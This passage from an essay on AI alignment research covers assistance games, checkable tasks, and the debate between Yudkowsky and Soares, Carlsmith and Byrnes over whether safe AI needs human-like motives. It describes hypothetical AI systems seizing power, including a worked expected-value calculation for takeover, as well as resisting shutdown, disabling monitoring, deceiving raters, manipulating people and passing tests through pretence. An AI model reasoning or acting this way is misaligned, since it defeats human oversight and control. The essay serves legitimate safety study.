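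The calculation depends on the 95%. Suppose that the cheapest flight lands two hours from the city, which users don't realise, so that their answers reveal nothing about which flight they would want if they knew. An assistant that follows the answers then earns $5-1=4$, less than if it had never asked. When a user says "the cheapest", its confidence in that flight rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.95}{0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.05}\approx 93\%,$$

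although it should have stayed at 40%. If the assistant asks again, gets the same answer for the same reason and treats it as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 99.6%. It now has no reason to ask a third time.

An assistance game therefore has the same weakness as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot's uncertainty about $\theta$ protects the person only if the robot is also suitably uncertain about how the person's behaviour reflects $\theta$. With that second uncertainty, the robot again has to separate the person's values from their mistakes. People may also act strategically. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people, who may exaggerate what they want to get a larger share of its help. If the robot assumes their behaviour shows what they really want, it will learn the exaggerated preferences.

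The robot also has to give the person's real goal some probability at the start, because no answer can raise a probability of zero. Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised this to about $10^{400}$ in a building game similar to Minecraft. But a goal in that game is a structure to build, which is much easier to describe than what someone wants from a career.

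Finding the best strategy is also hard. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the general solution still takes too much computation for a robot to find as it acts. For a version in which the two players learn over many rounds, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives an efficient method that approaches $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve quickly is wrong.

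### Tasks that a machine can check

Some tasks don't need a rater to decide whether an answer is correct. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. It can check proofs it couldn't have found, and a confident tone has no effect on it. Code can be checked in a similar way, by running a program and comparing its output with the right result, though a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* identifies training on such checks as one of the main causes of recent AI progress. In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond human experts, and computers have verified their proofs.

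Progress is slower where no such check exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), three researchers who study AI's effects on society describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the result measures the gap only as of 2026.

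It is harder still to check judgements of value, such as whether a safer job is worth a lower salary, because there is no experiment to rerun. Even a proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses the question they meant to ask and whether the question was worth answering.

Jain and colleagues argue that people should keep a role in oversight because they are, by definition, more accurate than AI about their own preferences. This is true of what people care about, but not of the facts. A critique that quotes the penalty clause would correct the tenant who picked the smoother lease summary, while leaving them to decide how much the penalty matters.

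Help of this kind can therefore improve value judgements by correcting the factual beliefs behind them. It is much harder to test whether it also improves people's judgements once they agree on the facts. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks for which debate is most needed, but they used maths because its answers can be scored. A test of debate about values would need an answer key, which would record what some group had decided. A high score would show that the judges had come to agree with that group, but a sufficiently persuasive debater could bring about that agreement even if the group was wrong.

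## Does the learner need human-like motives to be safe?

Even raters who get good help will miss some mistakes, so a learner's motives will probably differ somewhat from theirs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this difference will be fatal once AI systems become powerful enough. Others think a system with strange motives could still be safe, and still others think developers should model its motives on the drives that make people kind and honest.

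### The argument from alien motives

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), sets out the book's central argument roughly as follows:

1. Training by anything like current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high reward.
2. The world such a system would most want is one that people would consider almost worthless.
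3. A superintelligent system with these drives could take over the world and reshape it to suit them.
4. Therefore, if people build superintelligence by such methods, it will take over and create a world that is almost worthless to them.

"Alien" here describes the concepts behind a system's goals. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would count as human-like in this sense if its concept of a paperclip matched people's.

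Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting things like sex and rich food. These desires led to descendants until technology offered new options, such as condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI's drives will similarly stop producing the behaviour its training rewarded when it has more options.

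Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made early humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty from human writing before developers train them to be honest, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. As of November 2025, Carlsmith also saw no especially worrying case of a model turning against people in pursuit of a truly strange goal. Models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to pursue recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or surviving. Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motives will be alien, and asks what would follow if they are.

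The claim that alien motives would lead to a worthless world relies on an older idea, that human values are fragile. If a powerful system pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, it may sacrifice everything those values leave out. Yudkowsky has said that the book's argument doesn't depend on the values being only slightly wrong, because current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects a system's goals to look roughly right in training and to be far off elsewhere.

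### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith accepts that current methods can't produce an AI that people could safely allow to pursue its own long-term goals without limit or correction. Even an AI with perfect values would probably take control, because power would help it achieve its goals, so Carlsmith prefers to aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue". Going rogue includes resisting shutdown or copying itself to outside computers. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a better aim for now but expect it to fail.

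One reason they give is that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, so it could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting more power is different from deciding to seize it. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at −50. With a 20% chance of success, an attempt is worth −20 on average, so the system does better to keep working. With a 90% chance, an attempt is worth 85, and only a strong aversion to the takeover itself would stop it. Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest for systems that are capable enough to help with safety research but could not easily take over.

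Such an aversion would have to apply to actions themselves, whatever their results. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies they told would tell the first one. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject rogue actions the way the honest person rejects lies.

Teaching a system to reject rogue actions may require less precision than giving it the right long-term goals. An image classifier can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even though some doctored images fool it but would not fool a person. Its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours but is good enough for this purpose. Searching for the most catlike image possible would be a harsher test, because it would lead to cases where the two concepts might differ most. Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising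 a cat than like finding the most catlike image.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people may also disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, and both can still be trustworthy. The AI would be safe if it never met a case where the difference was dangerous. It might behave oddly in some situations without trying to seize power.

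The comparison with cat photographs is weaker when a system has both a demanding goal and a rule that limits how it can pursue that goal. An AI instructed to make money without lying might look for statements that are true but misleading. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, in which a system blocked from one harmful plan finds a similar plan that the rule does not cover. This search tests the rule as severely as the search for the perfect cat tests a classifier. Carlsmith agrees that small errors in a rule are dangerous when the rule must restrain a system powerfully pursuing something else. The rule also needs the right weight, since the system will break a weak rule under pressure and could become obsessed with never breaking an absolute one.

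Carlsmith hopes to reduce the conflict by having the system pursue long-term goals only because its instructions tell it to. If its motivation to follow instructions failed in some strange situation, its pursuit of the goal might weaken too, leaving it useless but not dangerous. A commenter on the essay doubts this, arguing that once the system has a task, it may treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing.

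### What this asks of raters

Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a four-step route to such a system. Developers would make sure that it follows instructions where it can't do catastrophic harm, and that it isn't merely pretending. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could rely on it to follow instructions where catastrophe is possible. Finally, they would give it instructions that rule out rogue actions.

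People can only know whether a system follows instructions if they judge its behaviour accurately. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside inaccurate training data when comparing AI motives with image classifiers, which is a large exception. If raters miss lies in a predictable way, their ratings favour an evaluation simulator over a schmonest system, and the simulator will be dishonest more often as its work becomes harder to follow.

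Carlsmith warns that rewarding undetected lies or cheating could give a system dangerous motives. But we don't yet know which flaws in feedback lead to which behaviour, and a system that sometimes cheats will not necessarily try to take over the world. Raters are also better at judging some things than others. An engineer who can't tell whether a proof is sound can still see from a complete log that the system tried to disable its monitoring. The argument for tolerating alien motives is therefore more convincing when the concern is flagrant rogue actions that raters can see than when it is subtle dishonesty.

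Some evidence suggests that good judgement does not carry over automatically to new situations. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) created 69 tests of how reward models apply human feedback to situations unlike those they trained on. By default, the models favoured personas that resembled internet text rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed instructions. Carlsmith finds chat assistants' behaviour in new situations since then fairly encouraging, but that is a general impression of systems in use, while Clymer and colleagues tested specific changes in situation.

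Researchers also disagree about how far good behaviour has to carry over from training to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could limit the gap by increasing a system's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the system couldn't tell which tasks were in the sample, dangerous tasks would look just like the ones it trained on. But people would still need to judge the sampled work, and Carlsmith calls it a key open question whether they can do so with AI help.

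### Learning the reward too well

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motivation, is more worried about feedback. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he considers a future AI that learns in roughly the way a brain does. One learning process improves its understanding of the world, and another adjusts its desires to match a built-in reward function. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its errors. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, the system could learn to kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

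Stopping the adjustment early helps only if the system learns the intended desire before the unintended one. Byrnes doubts it would. Both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" require the system to keep track of what others believe. The second is probably easier to learn, since people get visibly annoyed when they catch someone misleading them.

Stopping early also leaves the system to extend its concepts to new cases, such as a technology that fits some of the usual associations of "human flourishing" but not others. A person would consider the case and consult their own feelings. A system without similar feelings might settle the question in a way people would find appalling. A commenter replies that models like Claude already reason well about unusual moral cases, and that people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history few objected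 to the slavery they saw around them. Models have read plenty of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so Byrnes expects truly new cases to be harder for them.

Compassion partly protects people from learning that they can benefit from hidden harm. Byrnes imagines a being that offers someone a small bubble tea in exchange for letting it vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but most people would refuse because even the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion mainly around others and do not unlearn it when they are alone. An AI that is rewarded only for its visible behaviour has no such protection, so it learns from each undetected offence that offending works.

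### Borrowing human drives

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, therefore bases the approach on human drives. Two seem most useful. Sympathy makes people feel good when others feel good. The desire for approval makes people want others to think well of them, and this desire can develop into pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

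Neither sympathy nor a desire for approval is safe by itself. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. One that wanted people's approval might flatter them or, if it wanted their approval in the long run, brainwash them. Byrnes hopes that pride would restrain both drives, but the AI has to be proud of the right thing. If it learns what to be proud of from people's reactions, it may learn to seem honest, since people approve of anyone who seems honest. Byrnes would prefer that the AI's pride in honesty grow out of a dislike of being confused, as it may in people who love working things out and explaining them.

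The result would be an AI that tries to find the truth about humanity's situation and reports it, even when people don't want to hear it. Byrnes expects this plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse, including an AI that mainly wants to be a helpful assistant. The AI might care about the wrong things, such as the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might also depend on the chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence could eliminate. The human precedent is mixed, since power has corrupted many people.

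The brain-like AI that Byrnes describes does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the drives in a machine. Byrnes and Carlsmith could both be right, because the systems Carlsmith has in mind start with concepts learned from human writing, and brain-like AI may not.

### Reasoning about values as people would

In some tasks, avoiding obvious misbehaviour is not enough. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will sometimes have to extend human concepts to new cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. There may be no objectively correct answer in such a case, but people can still care that the system reasons as they would. Most mistakes of this kind are not disastrous. People already live with disagreements about whether a hot dog is a sandwich and, more seriously, whether a particular remark was dishonest.

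Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept where mistakes could be catastrophic, since people would lose control of their future if AI systems systematically manipulated them. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it is much less clear whether an emotional speech is. A highly capable AI would constantly face unfamiliar versions of this question, because it could predict people's reactions to its words far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can.

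The AI often couldn't ask people what they consider acceptable. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might not be time. The AI might also know that people will say yes to one description of the situation and no to another, so its choice of description would determine their answer. This weakens the proposal that a learner facing a new case should describe the consequences and let people decide. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), traces the difficulty to people's goals, which are unsettled and open to influence. That makes it hard to say in principle how good advice differs from manipulation.

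Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason about ethical questions as people would, but getting them to do so is harder. Unlike a forecast, an ethical judgement can't be checked against later events. Ratings are especially poor evidence of manipulation, since someone the AI has manipulated may rate the conversation highly.

This brings back much of the need for human-like motives. A system with a slightly odd concept of manipulation might avoid brainwashing people but still mislead them in subtle cases, where small differences between concepts matter most. Carlsmith would ideally postpone such cases by first building systems that avoid obvious rogue behaviour, then using them to work out how to make later systems more human-like. But the systems helping with that research may already be able to manipulate the researchers, so the researchers can't postpone the problem of subtle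 manipulation.

A commenter on the essay adds that people disagree deeply about how to do philosophy, so developers would have to either impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of disagreement. The commenter finds neither option acceptable.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success:

| Position | What counts as success | Motives required |
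|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's argument | The world the AI most wants is good for people | Almost exactly the right values |
| Carlsmith on rogue behaviour | The AI follows instructions and rejects rogue actions in the situations it meets | Possibly alien |
| Carlsmith on manipulation | The AI extends human concepts as people would on reflection | Close to human, at least for these concepts |
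| Byrnes | The AI stays honest and considerate when nobody can catch it | Modelled on some human social drives |

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI will end up in control, so they use the strictest standard, which is that it must recover people's values. Carlsmith asks only for safety, so his argument can hold even if an AI's values are imperfect. Good behavior by today's assistants does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that cares only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control.

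More useful evidence would show how systems fail. Developers could train systems on tasks that raters judge accurately, then test them on harder tasks that only experts with plenty of time can judge. If their mistakes were mostly odd but harmless, that would support Carlsmith. If more of the mistakes involved seeking power or evading oversight as systems became more capable, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

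Researchers could test Byrnes's claim about the order of learning by using raters who miss a known share of lies and checking throughout training whether the system is honest when those raters can't catch a lie. If it learned to avoid detection before it learned to be honest, stopping training early would not help. To test for manipulation, researchers could describe the same choice to people in several ways and see whether the system picks the description that helps them understand the choice or the one that steers them toward a particular answer.

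None of these tests can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well only for that reason would pass them all, so developers would also need a way to detect pretence without relying on the system's behaviour.
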